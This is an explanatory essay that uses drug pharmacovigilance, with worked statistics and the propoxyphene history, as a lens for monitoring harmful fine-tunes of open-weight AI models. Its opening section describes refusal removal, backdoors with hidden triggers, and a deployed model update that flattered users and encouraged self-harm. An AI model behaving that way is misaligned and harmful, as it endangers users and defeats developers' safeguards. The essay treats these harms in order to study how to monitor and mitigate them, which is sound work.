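# Pharmacovigilance for derivative AI models: monitoring harmful fine-tunes after a model's release

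## What a toxic metabolite and a harmful fine-tune are

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, chiefly after regulators have approved them. Regulators need it partly because the body turns a medicine into other substances, called metabolites, and a few of these do damage that the original drug does not. Something loosely similar happens to AI models that developers publish for anyone to download. Other people alter the models and publish the new versions, some of which cause harm that the developer's tests never showed. How useful pharmacovigilance is as a guide to monitoring altered models depends on how close the similarity is.

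### How the body changes a drug

Many drugs dissolve in fat more readily than in water, which makes them hard for the kidneys to remove. The body therefore alters them chemically first, mostly in the liver. *Drug Metabolism*, Le's reference entry for clinicians, describes two phases. In phase I, an enzyme adds or changes a chemical group on the molecule, or splits the molecule. In phase II, the body attaches the molecule to a substance it already contains, which usually makes the molecule soluble enough to leave in urine or bile. Some drugs go through only one phase.

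In StatPearls, an online medical reference, Susa, Hussain and Preuss describe how the sedative diazepam follows this route. Phase I turns it into desmethyldiazepam and then into oxazepam, and both affect the patient much as diazepam does. The effect ends only when phase II attaches another molecule to oxazepam and the body excretes the result.

A metabolite may be inactive, useful or toxic. Most are inactive, though Le notes that some are more active than the drug they came from. Drug makers use this in prodrugs, which do little until the body converts them into the active substance. Toxic metabolites arise because the same chemistry can produce an unstable intermediate that binds to proteins in the surrounding cell. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a familiar example. According to *Protein Targets of Acetaminophen Covalent Binding in Rat and Mouse Liver*, the liver converts 10 to 15 per cent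 of the drug into a reactive compound, NAPQI, which a protective molecule normally neutralises, but when there is too much NAPQI, the excess binds to liver proteins.

The amount of a substance in the body matters, and it can rise gradually through accumulation, which occurs when the substance enters the body, or forms in it, faster than the body removes it. Ruscin and Linnebur explain in *Pharmacokinetics in Older Adults* that with regular doses the level rises for five or six half-lives before it stabilizes. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the substance present. Some sedatives and their active metabolites stay in older patients' bodies so long that signs of poisoning may appear only days or weeks after treatment starts. Failing kidneys can further increase the proportion of metabolite to drug, as *Accumulation of normeperidine, an active metabolite of meperidine*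 (1977) showed for the painkiller meperidine.

### Why trials miss some harms

Companies do a limited search for these problems before approval. The sponsor, the company that holds a drug's approval and the duties that come with it, must first give the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) evidence from clinical trials. Investigators in those trials record adverse events, which are harmful occurrences after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused them. For a long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) sets the usual expectation at 1,500 people exposed to the drug, of whom 300 to 600 take it for six months and 100 for a year.

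Those numbers limit what a trial can find. Under the rule of three, if none of n patients has a particular event, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is because, if each patient has the event with probability p, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if a trial of 1,500 patients finds no cases of a harm, that harm could still affect as many as about 1 user in 500. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would produce no cases in about 86 per cent of such trials, but would injure roughly 100 of the first million people to take the drug.

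Harms that take a year to develop are harder to rule out, because only the 100 people who took the drug for a year can reveal them. The same rule gives a ceiling of 3 in 100 for these harms. In its guideline on trial length, FDA acknowledges that some serious reactions may occur only after more than six months of treatment, and it treats the number of patients to follow for a full year as largely a matter of judgement.

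A trial may also enrol few of the people in whom a metabolite builds up, because genes, liver disease, advanced heart failure and other medicines all change how fast a person metabolises a drug. In *Step 5*, a public guide to monitoring after approval, FDA calls complete safety information at approval "impossible" and expects the true picture to emerge over months and years on the market.

### How other people change a released model

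An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model only through its own servers, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open source in the usual sense, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. As a result, people who modify such a model or later investigate a harm often cannot see the data and code used to train it.

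Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, far more than a small team could pay. One good reason to publish weights is that such a team can then adapt an existing model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. But people with worse intentions can adapt it too.

The released model is the parent model, and a derivative is any model that someone makes from its weights. There are several ways to make one:

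- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change its behaviour or skills.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by a form of averaging, so that the result has several parents.
- Compression stores the weights less precisely, or drops some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Whoever compresses a model usually wants its behaviour to stay as it was.
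- Direct editing changes selected weights without a further round of training.

This definition excludes distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older one's outputs, because the new model need not contain any of the older one's weights.

Refusal removal changes a model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. People share both harmless and harmful derivatives on model hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload a model for others to download.

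### Inherited, amplified and introduced harm

A derivative can do harm for three different reasons, and they call for different responses.

An inherited harm is one the parent already had. If a certain kind of crafted message reliably tricks a parent model into ignoring its instructions, the same message may also trick a medical note-taker that a firm builds on that parent. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on open-weight models inherit such flaws, and the parent's developer cannot guarantee that they will adopt a corrected version.

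An amplified harm is one the parent had to some degree and the modification made worse. For example, a school might fine-tune a model on ordinary lesson material and find that it now answers dangerous questions that the parent nearly always refused. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. Refusal removal is usually an amplified harm too, since the parent already contained the knowledge that the derivative now outputs without refusing.

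An introduced harm is one the modification created. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If someone plants a backdoor in a derivative, testing the parent won't reveal it, because the parent doesn't have it.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. The modification introduces the ability to produce that material, but it also relies on the parent model's general ability to depict people. How much of the harm to attribute to the modification and how much to the parent is partly a factual question and partly a choice about responsibility.

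Metabolites vary in roughly the same way. Diazepam's metabolites continue its effects, and some other drugs have metabolites that are stronger than the drug itself. NAPQI, a metabolite of acetaminophen, damages liver cells in a way that acetaminophen itself does not.

### Where the comparison fits and where it slips

| Medicines | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Parent model | A drug has approved uses; a general-purpose model has no fixed list of them |
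| Metabolite | Derivative | A metabolite forms inside one patient; a derivative can spread to any number of users |
| Patient | Person harmed | The patient took the drug; the person harmed may never have used the model |
| Sponsor | Developer | A sponsor's duties come with its approval; a developer may never have needed one |
| Pharmacy | Model hub | A pharmacy dispenses known products; a hub carries uploads from strangers |
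| Recall | Takedown | A recall brings back unsold stock; a takedown leaves downloaded copies where they are |

In April 2025, OpenAI recalled an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it had published the weights, and the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hub can still delist a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. Delisting does little to stop a determined person who already has a copy or knows someone who does.

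The accumulation of a metabolite in the body has no exact counterpart in AI models. The closest is the spread of copies of a harmful fine-tune, but this comparison understates the AI problem, because a healthy body clears most metabolites in time, while a model file stays on a disk until somebody deletes it.

The most visible difference is that a person chooses to make a fine-tune, whereas a metabolite forms through chemical reactions. Patients vary in how much of a metabolite they form and how long it stays in their bodies, but a given molecule can undergo only a limited set of reactions, and FDA expects sponsors to work out a drug's metabolic pathways as part of assessing its risks. A model's developer has no comparable list, because people can fine-tune toward almost any end, and someone who wants a harmful model can try another method if the first one fails. People also make further models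 from these derivatives, often after the derivatives have passed through several hands in several countries.

Someone who chooses to modify a model may not intend harm, though. The school in the example above chose to modify its model but did not intend the result, much as a doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects. A monitoring system built only to catch bad actors would miss cases like this.

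Whether anything like pharmacovigilance could work for derivatives depends on the answers to four questions. One is whether derivatives reliably keep their parent's harms. If they do, a harm found in one model is evidence about all its relatives; otherwise, somebody has to examine each version separately. Another is whether investigators can trace a derivative's lineage, the record of which model it came from. A patient can normally name the drug they took, but that record may rest on what the uploader declared or on what an investigator can infer.

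Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of adverse events from patients, clinicians or companies. To turn a count of reports into a rate, they also need the exposure, which is how many people used the product and how much. It is unclear who would file a report about a derivative, or who would know how many people had run it. A safety signal is information suggesting a new or stronger link between a product and a harm, which someone then has to investigate. When a signal about a drug holds up, the regulator can add a warning to the label or take stronger measures, and it has a sponsor to deal with. When the signal is about a derivative, the file may have been posted by an anonymous account and already saved by thousands of people.

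## How drug regulators turn case reports into safety signals

Reports about individual patients are still the main source of safety signals for medicines already on the market, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025). In a case that FDA published on a conference poster in 2024, a 60-year-old man injected tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. About 30 minutes later he had a rash and his throat closed. Emergency department staff gave him steroids and an antihistamine. He recovered and stopped taking the drug, and an endocrinologist reported the case.

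A single report like this is rarely conclusive. It is useful mostly when combined with millions of others, which regulators can do only if the reports share a common format.

### What a report has to contain

The common form comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree technical standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied the current version since March 2026, and FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* gives companies in the United States the same guidance. Under EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), a valid report needs four elements:

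- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected medicine
- at least one adverse event, or another observation that regulators want to know about, such as an overdose

The tirzepatide case has all four. "Identifiable" means only that a specific, real person exists. The patient's age or sex is therefore enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous if the company knows that there is one. A statement that "a few patients" developed rashes does not qualify until somebody can connect a rash to a particular patient. A social media username alone does not qualify either, because it does not establish that a real person is behind the account.

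For reporting purposes, regulators treat every spontaneous report as a suspicion that the medicine caused the event, even if the reporter offers no opinion.

A report with only these four elements is valid but not very informative. The US form also has fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, other medicines, the lot number and the National Drug Code, which identifies the product and the company that labels it. The last two matter when a fault lies in one batch or one manufacturer's version. But reporters often leave fields empty. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that 38.5 per cent of the reports in FDA's database lacked the patient's age.

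### Who must report, and how soon

In the United States, reporting to FDA or to the drug's sponsor is mostly voluntary for patients and clinicians, but the sponsor is required to report. The main US rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, obliges the sponsor to review safety information from any source, in any country, including scientific papers.

The reporting duty also applies to any manufacturer, packer or distributor whose name is on the label. These companies can report to FDA themselves or pass the case to the sponsor within five days. eCFR's *§ 310.305 Records and reports concerning adverse drug experiences* also requires companies that make, pack or distribute prescription drugs without an approved application to report serious, unexpected events.

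The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report an event that is serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts them at immediate risk of death, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events count as serious if, in medical judgement, they endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label omits it or describes only a milder or less specific version. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

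The company in the tirzepatide case classed the event as serious because of its medical significance. This was a judgement, since the man visited an emergency department but was not admitted to hospital. FDA's poster describes a test in which a small language model summarised the case and wrongly wrote that he had been admitted. The error matters because a hospital admission automatically makes an event serious.

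The 15-day deadline runs from "day zero", the day anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to establish the four elements. The original account of the tirzepatide case mentions a sales representative. If that person was the first at the company to hear the details, the 15 days started then, even if the safety department didn't know. New medical information starts another 15-day period for a follow-up report.

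The European Union's reporting deadlines depend only on how serious the reaction is. According to EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025), companies have 15 days to submit a serious suspected reaction from anywhere in the world, and 90 days to submit a non-serious one that occurred in the European Economic Area. Since December 2025, EMA has sent every organisation that submits reports a monthly list of those that were late.

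Cases that do not need an urgent report go into periodic reports. In the United States, the sponsor files these reports every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Each must summarise and analyse the period's cases and list any action the sponsor has taken, such as a label change or a new study. In the EU, companies submit periodic safety update reports, which EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) uses to check whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks.

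A company has a reason not to publicise harm from its own product, and US rules address this in two ways. FDA may withdraw a drug's approval, ending its sale, if the company fails to keep records or submit reports. The rules also don't treat a report as an admission that the drug caused the harm, so the company can still deny that it did.

### Where the reports go

Three large databases hold most of these reports. One is FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), launched on 11 March 2026 to replace the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Many researchers still call the drug data FAERS. FDA created AEMS to combine seven databases that covered products from vaccines to tobacco and received about 6 million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas FAERS released them quarterly.

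EMA runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, maintains VigiBase for the World Health Organization (WHO), whose international monitoring programme dates from 1968. The database sizes below come from Lakhan, EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), and Barrett and colleagues.

| Database | Operator | Contents | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
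| AEMS (drugs and biological products) | FDA | 32.8 million reports | March 2026 |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases | December 2025 |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for WHO | 44 million reports | January 2026 |

Adding these figures together would count many patients more than once. EMA forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO in 2025, and FDA's database includes about 10 million reports from outside the United States. Even within one database, a case may have an initial report and several updates, so EudraVigilance has far more reports than cases.

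Updates to a report cause little trouble if the database links them to the original. Duplicates are harder to handle because nothing links them. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or several companies may each submit the same case from a medical journal. Barrett and colleagues built a program that compares pairs of reports in VigiBase and gives more weight to a match on something rare, such as an uncommon drug, than to a match on paracetamol. For medicines, 54 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates, and it found between 40 and 86 per cent of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. It did better than the older method but still missed many duplicates. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in EudraVigilance in 2025.

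Staff must also translate the reporters' words into standard terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA before anyone can count events. In the tirzepatide case, "throat closed" became "pharyngeal swelling", so that a search could find it alongside cases that other people described differently.

### Looking for events that turn up too often

Report databases lack reliable exposure figures, so analysts check instead whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This is disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the drug under review:

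| | Reports with the event | Reports without the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 230 | 99,770 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the reports for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 99,000) ≈ 14.9

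The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. For each row, the odds are the number of reports with the event divided by the number without it:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 × 98,800) / (970 × 200) ≈ 15.3

The two results are close because the event is uncommon in both rows. When an event accounts for a large share of a drug's reports, the ROR can be much higher than the PRR.

A high ratio could still be a coincidence, so analysts combine it with other conditions. A widely used rule, proposed by Evans, Waller and Davis in 2001, flags a drug-event pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what analysts would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. Here it is about 326, so the pair passes easily.

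An ROR usually counts as a signal if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval exceeds 1, again with a minimum number of reports, often three or five. The standard error of the ROR's natural logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or about 0.198 here, which gives an interval from about 10.4 to 22.5. These thresholds are conventions, and lower ones would catch some problems earlier but give reviewers more false alarms to read.

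Small counts are especially likely to cause false alarms. Suppose there is one report of a rare event with a rarely used drug, when 0.01 reports would be expected by chance. That one report is 100 times the expected count, but a database with a huge number of possible drug and event pairs will contain many such coincidences.

Bayesian shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling ratios based on little data towards 1, the value for no association. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a simple form that adds one half to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. The ratio of 100 then becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. In the worked table, the expected count is 1,000 × 230 / 100,000 = 2.3, so the ratio falls only from 13.0 to 30.5 / 2.8, or about 10.9. It falls less because it is based on 30 reports, which are less likely to be due to chance.

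The Centre expresses the shrunken ratio as a base-2 logarithm, called the information component, and usually looks for a lower 95 per cent limit above zero. That limit is about 2.8 for the worked table and well below zero for the single report. FDA has used a related measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, with a common threshold of 2 for the lower limit. But shrinkage can delay a signal about a real but very rare harm until more cases arrive.

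### Why none of these numbers is a risk

A PRR of 14.9 does not mean that the drug's users are 14.9 times as likely to suffer the event. Thirty reports would amount to 3 for every 1,000 users if 10,000 people took the drug, but 1 for every 100,000 if 3 million people took it, and the PRR would be the same in both cases. FDA therefore warns people who use AEMS that its reports cannot show how often an event occurs. A large number of reports also does not mean that a drug is especially dangerous. Lakhan found that Humira, an arthritis drug, had the most reports of any product name, at 662,612, but noted that such totals depend on how widely doctors prescribe a drug and how long it has been on sale.

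A disproportionality ratio also depends on what else has been reported. If a drug doubled the frequency of every kind of adverse event, each event's share of its reports would stay roughly the same, and every PRR would be close to 1. Reports about another product can also hide a signal, which specialists call masking. If the other drugs in the worked table had 2,000 reports of the event instead of 200, perhaps because one of them was well known for it, the PRR would drop to about 1.5, and the usual rule would no longer flag the pair. An EMA working group has assessed how much masking COVID-19 reports caused.

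Errors in the data can also inflate the ratio. If 15 of the 30 reports in the example were duplicates, removing them would cut the PRR from 14.9 to about 7.5. Lakhan adds that news coverage, official warnings and lawsuits can prompt people to report an event they would otherwise ignore.

Even an accurate ratio would not prove that the medicine caused the event. The illness being treated may have caused it, or another medicine that people often take at the same time. A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports.

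### Deciding whether the drug was responsible

Causality assessment means judging whether a medicine caused an event. For a single case, reviewers consider the timing, other possible causes and whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. The US form also records whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug or reduced the dose, and whether it came back when they took the drug again. If it came back, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it, but doctors seldom give a drug again when the first reaction could have been fatal.

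In the tirzepatide case, the reaction came 30 minutes after an injection, which fits an allergy. The patient's recovery is weak evidence that the drug was the cause, because steroids and an antihistamine would have helped whatever the trigger. The report also omitted his medical history and his other medicines. WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre publish a scale that runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with further categories for cases that lack information. This case might rate no higher than "possible", since reviewers could not exclude another drug. Some reviewers instead use the Naranjo scale, which scores the answers to ten questions about matters such as timing, recovery and other possible causes. Both scales make assessments more consistent, but reviewers still have to use their judgement.

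A series of cases can support a stronger conclusion than a single case. Reviewers check whether the events follow a similar course, whether there is a plausible biological mechanism, and whether trials or studies of related drugs support the same conclusion.

In 2025, this stage filtered out most of the potential signals at EMA. Staff examined 1,201 in detail, about two-thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific literature. They closed 894, kept 99 under watch, sent 33 to PRAC for assessment and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. National regulators sent PRAC another 27. Of the 60 signals PRAC received, 26 led to changes in the product information, one led to a formal EU review and 21 were still under assessment. For the other 12, PRAC decided that routine monitoring was enough.

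Regulators did nearly all of this detection themselves. Between 2018 and 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies also searched EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. The companies sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators confirmed one. That is a low rate, although regulators were screening the same data and may have found many of the real problems first. The EU has since ended the pilot.

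### Health records, Sentinel and required studies

Once a signal looks credible, regulators want to know how often the harm occurs among people who take the drug. Case reports can't show this, but health records and insurance claims often can, because they also cover people who took the drug and stayed well. Active surveillance means searching such records for a drug's effects without waiting for reports.

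The main US system for this is FDA's Sentinel. Congress ordered FDA to develop such a system in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 and set a target of access to data on 100 million patients by 2012. Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers, in a common format. FDA's team writes a program that defines the drug, the event and a comparison group. The insurers and health systems run the program and normally send back summary results instead of patients' files.

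Suppose 50,000 people start the drug and 40 of them are hospitalized with the event within six months, compared with 10 among 50,000 similar people who start an alternative. The rates are 8 and 2 per 10,000, so the drug's users face four times the risk, or 6 extra cases per 10,000 people. A doctor can weigh those extra cases against the drug's benefits, which would be impossible with a PRR.

The comparison's reliability depends on how well the groups match. If doctors reserve the drug for sicker patients, it will look more dangerous than it is, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the records contain. Claims data also miss medicines that people buy without insurance and symptoms that never lead to treatment. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* (Dimitsaki, 2024) warns that such records often contain errors and gaps, and that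 privacy rules make them hard to obtain. DARWIN, a similar network in the EU, has the same kinds of limitations.

If existing data are not enough to answer the question, a regulator can make the sponsor collect more. The 2007 law lets FDA require a study after approval to assess a known serious risk or a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the evidence suggests there may be one. FDA must first find that case reports and the active surveillance system would be insufficient. It can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would also be insufficient. This order limits the burden on patients and companies, but the most reliable evidence usually arrives last. EU regulators can also order a post-authorisation safety study, either as a condition of approval or later.

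### What a regulator can do

FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, as the 2007 law requires. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, FDA stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has found a causal link. After evaluating a signal, FDA may decide to do nothing. If it does act, its power comes largely from the sponsor's need for FDA approval to keep selling the drug.

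The mildest regulatory action is usually a change to the label, the official information for prescribers and patients. The change might list a new side effect, advise a blood test or tell doctors not to use the drug in people with liver disease. Before 2007, FDA had to negotiate the wording with the drug's sponsor and had few threats available short of withdrawing the drug. A law passed that year lets FDA notify the sponsor of new safety information. The sponsor then has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is necessary. If they cannot agree, FDA can order the change, and a sponsor that refuses may face fines.

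FDA can require a boxed warning for the most serious risks, which appears in a black border at the start of the prescribing information. The warning generally covers risks of death or serious injury that a doctor should consider before prescribing. The drug stays on sale as usual, so the warning works only if prescribers read it and change what they do.

A 2007 US law allows the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the drug's sponsor has to run. Some of these programmes do little more than inform patients. Stricter ones allow only certified doctors to prescribe the drug, or stop a pharmacy from dispensing it until the patient has a satisfactory test result. Such restricted distribution depends on the sponsor being able to refuse to supply anyone who does not take part.

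FDA can withdraw approval if no warning or restriction would make the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It must normally offer the sponsor a hearing first, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately if the danger to public health is imminent. Companies often remove a drug voluntarily before the formal process ends.

EU regulators have a comparable range of powers under Regulation 726/2004, which covers medicines authorised for the whole Union, and Directive 2001/83/EC, which governs national authorisations. Amendments adopted in 2010 strengthened both laws and created PRAC, which only makes recommendations. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission makes the binding decision and can change the authorisation's terms, suspend it or revoke it. For nationally authorised medicines, member states carry out the decision, and a member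 state can suspend a product on its own territory during an urgent EU review.

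## Two toxic metabolites, and how well drug monitoring performs

Two opioid painkillers, propoxyphene and codeine, give some idea of how well these procedures work when a metabolite causes much of the harm. Propoxyphene's metabolite builds up in almost anyone who takes the drug regularly, while codeine's is dangerous mainly to people whose bodies make unusually large amounts of it. Regulators took decades to remove propoxyphene from the market, and one of their warnings about codeine relied partly on a case report that investigators have since found to be falsified.

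### A metabolite that outlasts its drug

FDA approved propoxyphene in 1957 for mild to moderate pain. At the time, US law required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Companies sold propoxyphene as Darvon and, combined with acetaminophen, as Darvocet. Congress began requiring evidence of effectiveness in 1962, and FDA decided in 1969 that propoxyphene met that requirement, according to FDA's *MK Laboratories, Inc., et al.; Proposal To Withdraw Approval* (2014).

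The body converts propoxyphene mainly into norpropoxyphene, which the kidneys remove. Propoxyphene has a half-life of 6 to 12 hours, and norpropoxyphene has a half-life of 30 to 36 hours, according to the 2009 label for one brand, available from the online database DrugCentral. The usual dose was one tablet every four hours as needed, up to six a day, according to NCATS, a US government research centre. A patient on that schedule would take the next tablet long before clearing the norpropoxyphene from the last one.

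A simplified formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose each dose adds one unit of a substance, and the body clears it with a constant half-life. When the next dose arrives, a fraction f = 2^(−dosing interval / half-life) is still there. The level is therefore 1 + f just after the second dose and 1 + f + f² just after the third. With further doses the sum approaches a ceiling:

R = 1 / (1 − f) = 1 / (1 − 2^(−dosing interval / half-life))

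R is the final level as a multiple of the level after one dose. For a dose every four hours:

| Half-life | Fraction left after 4 hours (f) | Accumulation (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (propoxyphene, low end) | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 30 hours (norpropoxyphene, low end) | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 41 hours (norpropoxyphene, high end in people aged 70 to 78) | 0.93 | 15.3 |

Real patients would usually accumulate less than this because they sleep through some doses and the body takes time to form the metabolite. According to the label, norpropoxyphene's peak level rose fivefold after repeated doses in people aged 70 to 78.

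The metabolite also takes longer than propoxyphene to reach its plateau. According to the label, blood levels stop rising about 48 hours after regular dosing starts. That is reasonable for propoxyphene, but a substance with a 30-hour half-life would be only about two-thirds of the way to its plateau by then. A doctor who checked a patient after two days and found nothing wrong could miss a problem that appeared later in the week.

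Norpropoxyphene's persistence matters because the substance affects the heart. Heart cells control each beat by letting charged particles through channels in their membranes. In laboratory tests, propoxyphene and norpropoxyphene both blocked the sodium channels, and norpropoxyphene was about twice as potent. They blocked an important potassium channel about equally. The tests showed a plausible way for the drug to cause harm, but according to the 2009 label, it was still unclear whether ordinary doses had the same effects.

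### Why Britain and the EU acted first

Public Citizen, a US consumer group, petitioned the government in 1978 to ban propoxyphene or restrict it tightly, citing deaths among people who had taken it, often with alcohol or other drugs. The government refused. Donald Kennedy, then FDA commissioner, later explained that many older people with arthritis depended on the drug and that a ban could have harmed them.

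FDA chose stronger warnings instead, and the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, promised to teach doctors about the danger. A government appraisal found that Lilly had not run this campaign as FDA expected, according to Public Citizen's *Petition to ban all Propoxyphene (Darvon) products*. Richard Crout, who directed FDA's drug bureau at the time, had supported the plan. In a statement in Public Citizen's *Excerpts from the chronology of U.S. FDA inaction on Propoxyphene* (2010), he called it "a failed experiment" because nothing suggested that it had much effect on deaths.

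Britain announced in January 2005 that it would phase out co-proxamol, its name for propoxyphene combined with paracetamol. Its regulator considered the evidence of benefit poor and the danger in overdose unacceptable, and could not identify any group of patients for whom the benefits might outweigh the risks. From 2005, Sweden also withdrew its approvals. Other European countries reviewed the combination and reached different conclusions, so in November 2007 the European Commission asked EMA to assess it for the whole EU.

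EMA's medicines committee noticed that the number of reported fatal overdoses varied between countries, so it asked for coroners' records, hospital statistics, national death statistics and laboratory tests on people who had died. According to EMA's *Questions and answers on the withdrawal of the marketing authorisations* (2009), case reports and poison-centre data underestimated the number of deaths, and only complete forensic data and national mortality statistics showed the full extent of the problem. This may be because someone who dies at home may never reach a doctor who would file a report, but a coroner may still order a blood test.

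The committee also concluded that the combination worked no better than paracetamol alone for short-term pain. The gap between a helpful dose and a dangerous one was small. Many of the deaths were accidental, and often the person had taken tablets prescribed for someone else. The committee did not think warnings or smaller packs would solve this. On 25 June 2009 it recommended withdrawing every medicine that contained the drug, gradually enough for patients to switch to another treatment.

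By then there was some evidence that withdrawal worked. Co-proxamol caused an average of 37 poisoning deaths a year in Scotland between 2000 and 2004, and 10 in 2006, after the phase-out began. Total poisoning deaths also fell, and deaths from other common painkillers did not rise. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but the fall was large and came soon after prescriptions dropped.

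FDA had much of the same information. In January 2009 its outside advisers voted 14 to 12 against keeping propoxyphene on the market. In July, less than two weeks after EMA's recommendation, FDA rejected a second petition from Public Citizen and allowed sales to continue with a boxed warning about fatal overdose. FDA disputed that the drug damaged the heart when patients took it as directed, and said that reliable studies were lacking. Public Citizen complained that FDA's decision left out the data the group had submitted on propoxyphene deaths in Florida.

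European regulators acted earlier mainly because they gave more weight to overdoses. They counted accidents and tablet sharing among the risks of ordinary household use, and saw little benefit to weigh against the deaths. The FDA gave more weight to the drug's effects at recommended doses and expected a better label to reduce overdoses.

### The study that changed FDA's decision

FDA used the 2007 law to make Xanodyne, which by then owned the brands, study the drug's effect on the heart. Xanodyne first ran a smaller trial to find a suitable high dose for the main study. Healthy volunteers took propoxyphene or a placebo for 11 days. One group received 600 mg a day, the maximum on the label, and the next received 900 mg. Safety concerns stopped the trial before any group took more.

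The trial measured the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and electrically reset. FDA's 2010 safety announcement reports that the largest average increase over placebo was 29.8 milliseconds at 600 mg and 38.2 at 900 mg. According to an international guideline, drugs that lengthen the interval by more than 20 milliseconds on average are substantially more likely to cause dangerous heart rhythms. Two other electrical measures also changed, and they changed more at the higher dose.

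The timing of the largest change does not show how much the drug and its metabolite each contributed. At 600 mg it came seven hours after the last tablet, which would fit a metabolite that stays in the body for a long time, but at 900 mg it came after two hours. The FDA warned that older people and people with weak kidneys clear both substances more slowly and could be especially vulnerable.

On 19 November 2010, without waiting for the main study, FDA advised doctors to stop prescribing propoxyphene and announced that it had asked companies to withdraw it. The agency explained in *Propoxyphene-Containing Products*, its page on the drug's history, that the trial gave earlier safety signals "new importance". Propoxyphene was the first drug to leave the market because of a safety study required under the 2007 law, according to Pink Sheet's *Propoxyphene Marketing Halted By FDAAA-Required QT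 Safety Study*.

The trial settled whether labelled doses changed the heart's electrical activity, but not how many people had died as a result, because the volunteers were healthy and a longer QT interval is only a risk factor. Researchers in Tennessee tried to answer that question with insurance records and death certificates. In *Validation of a computer case definition for sudden cardiac death*, they first checked that the records could distinguish sudden heart deaths from overdoses among people who took opioids.

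The finished comparison covered nearly 1.9 million propoxyphene prescriptions. Users had the same rate of sudden cardiac death as similar people who took no opioid (ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.81 to 1.23), but were 1.85 times as likely to die from the toxic effects of medication (interval 1.07 to 3.19). These results support Europe's concern about overdose more than the FDA's concern about heart rhythm at normal doses, although the interval for cardiac death does not rule out a modest increase in risk.

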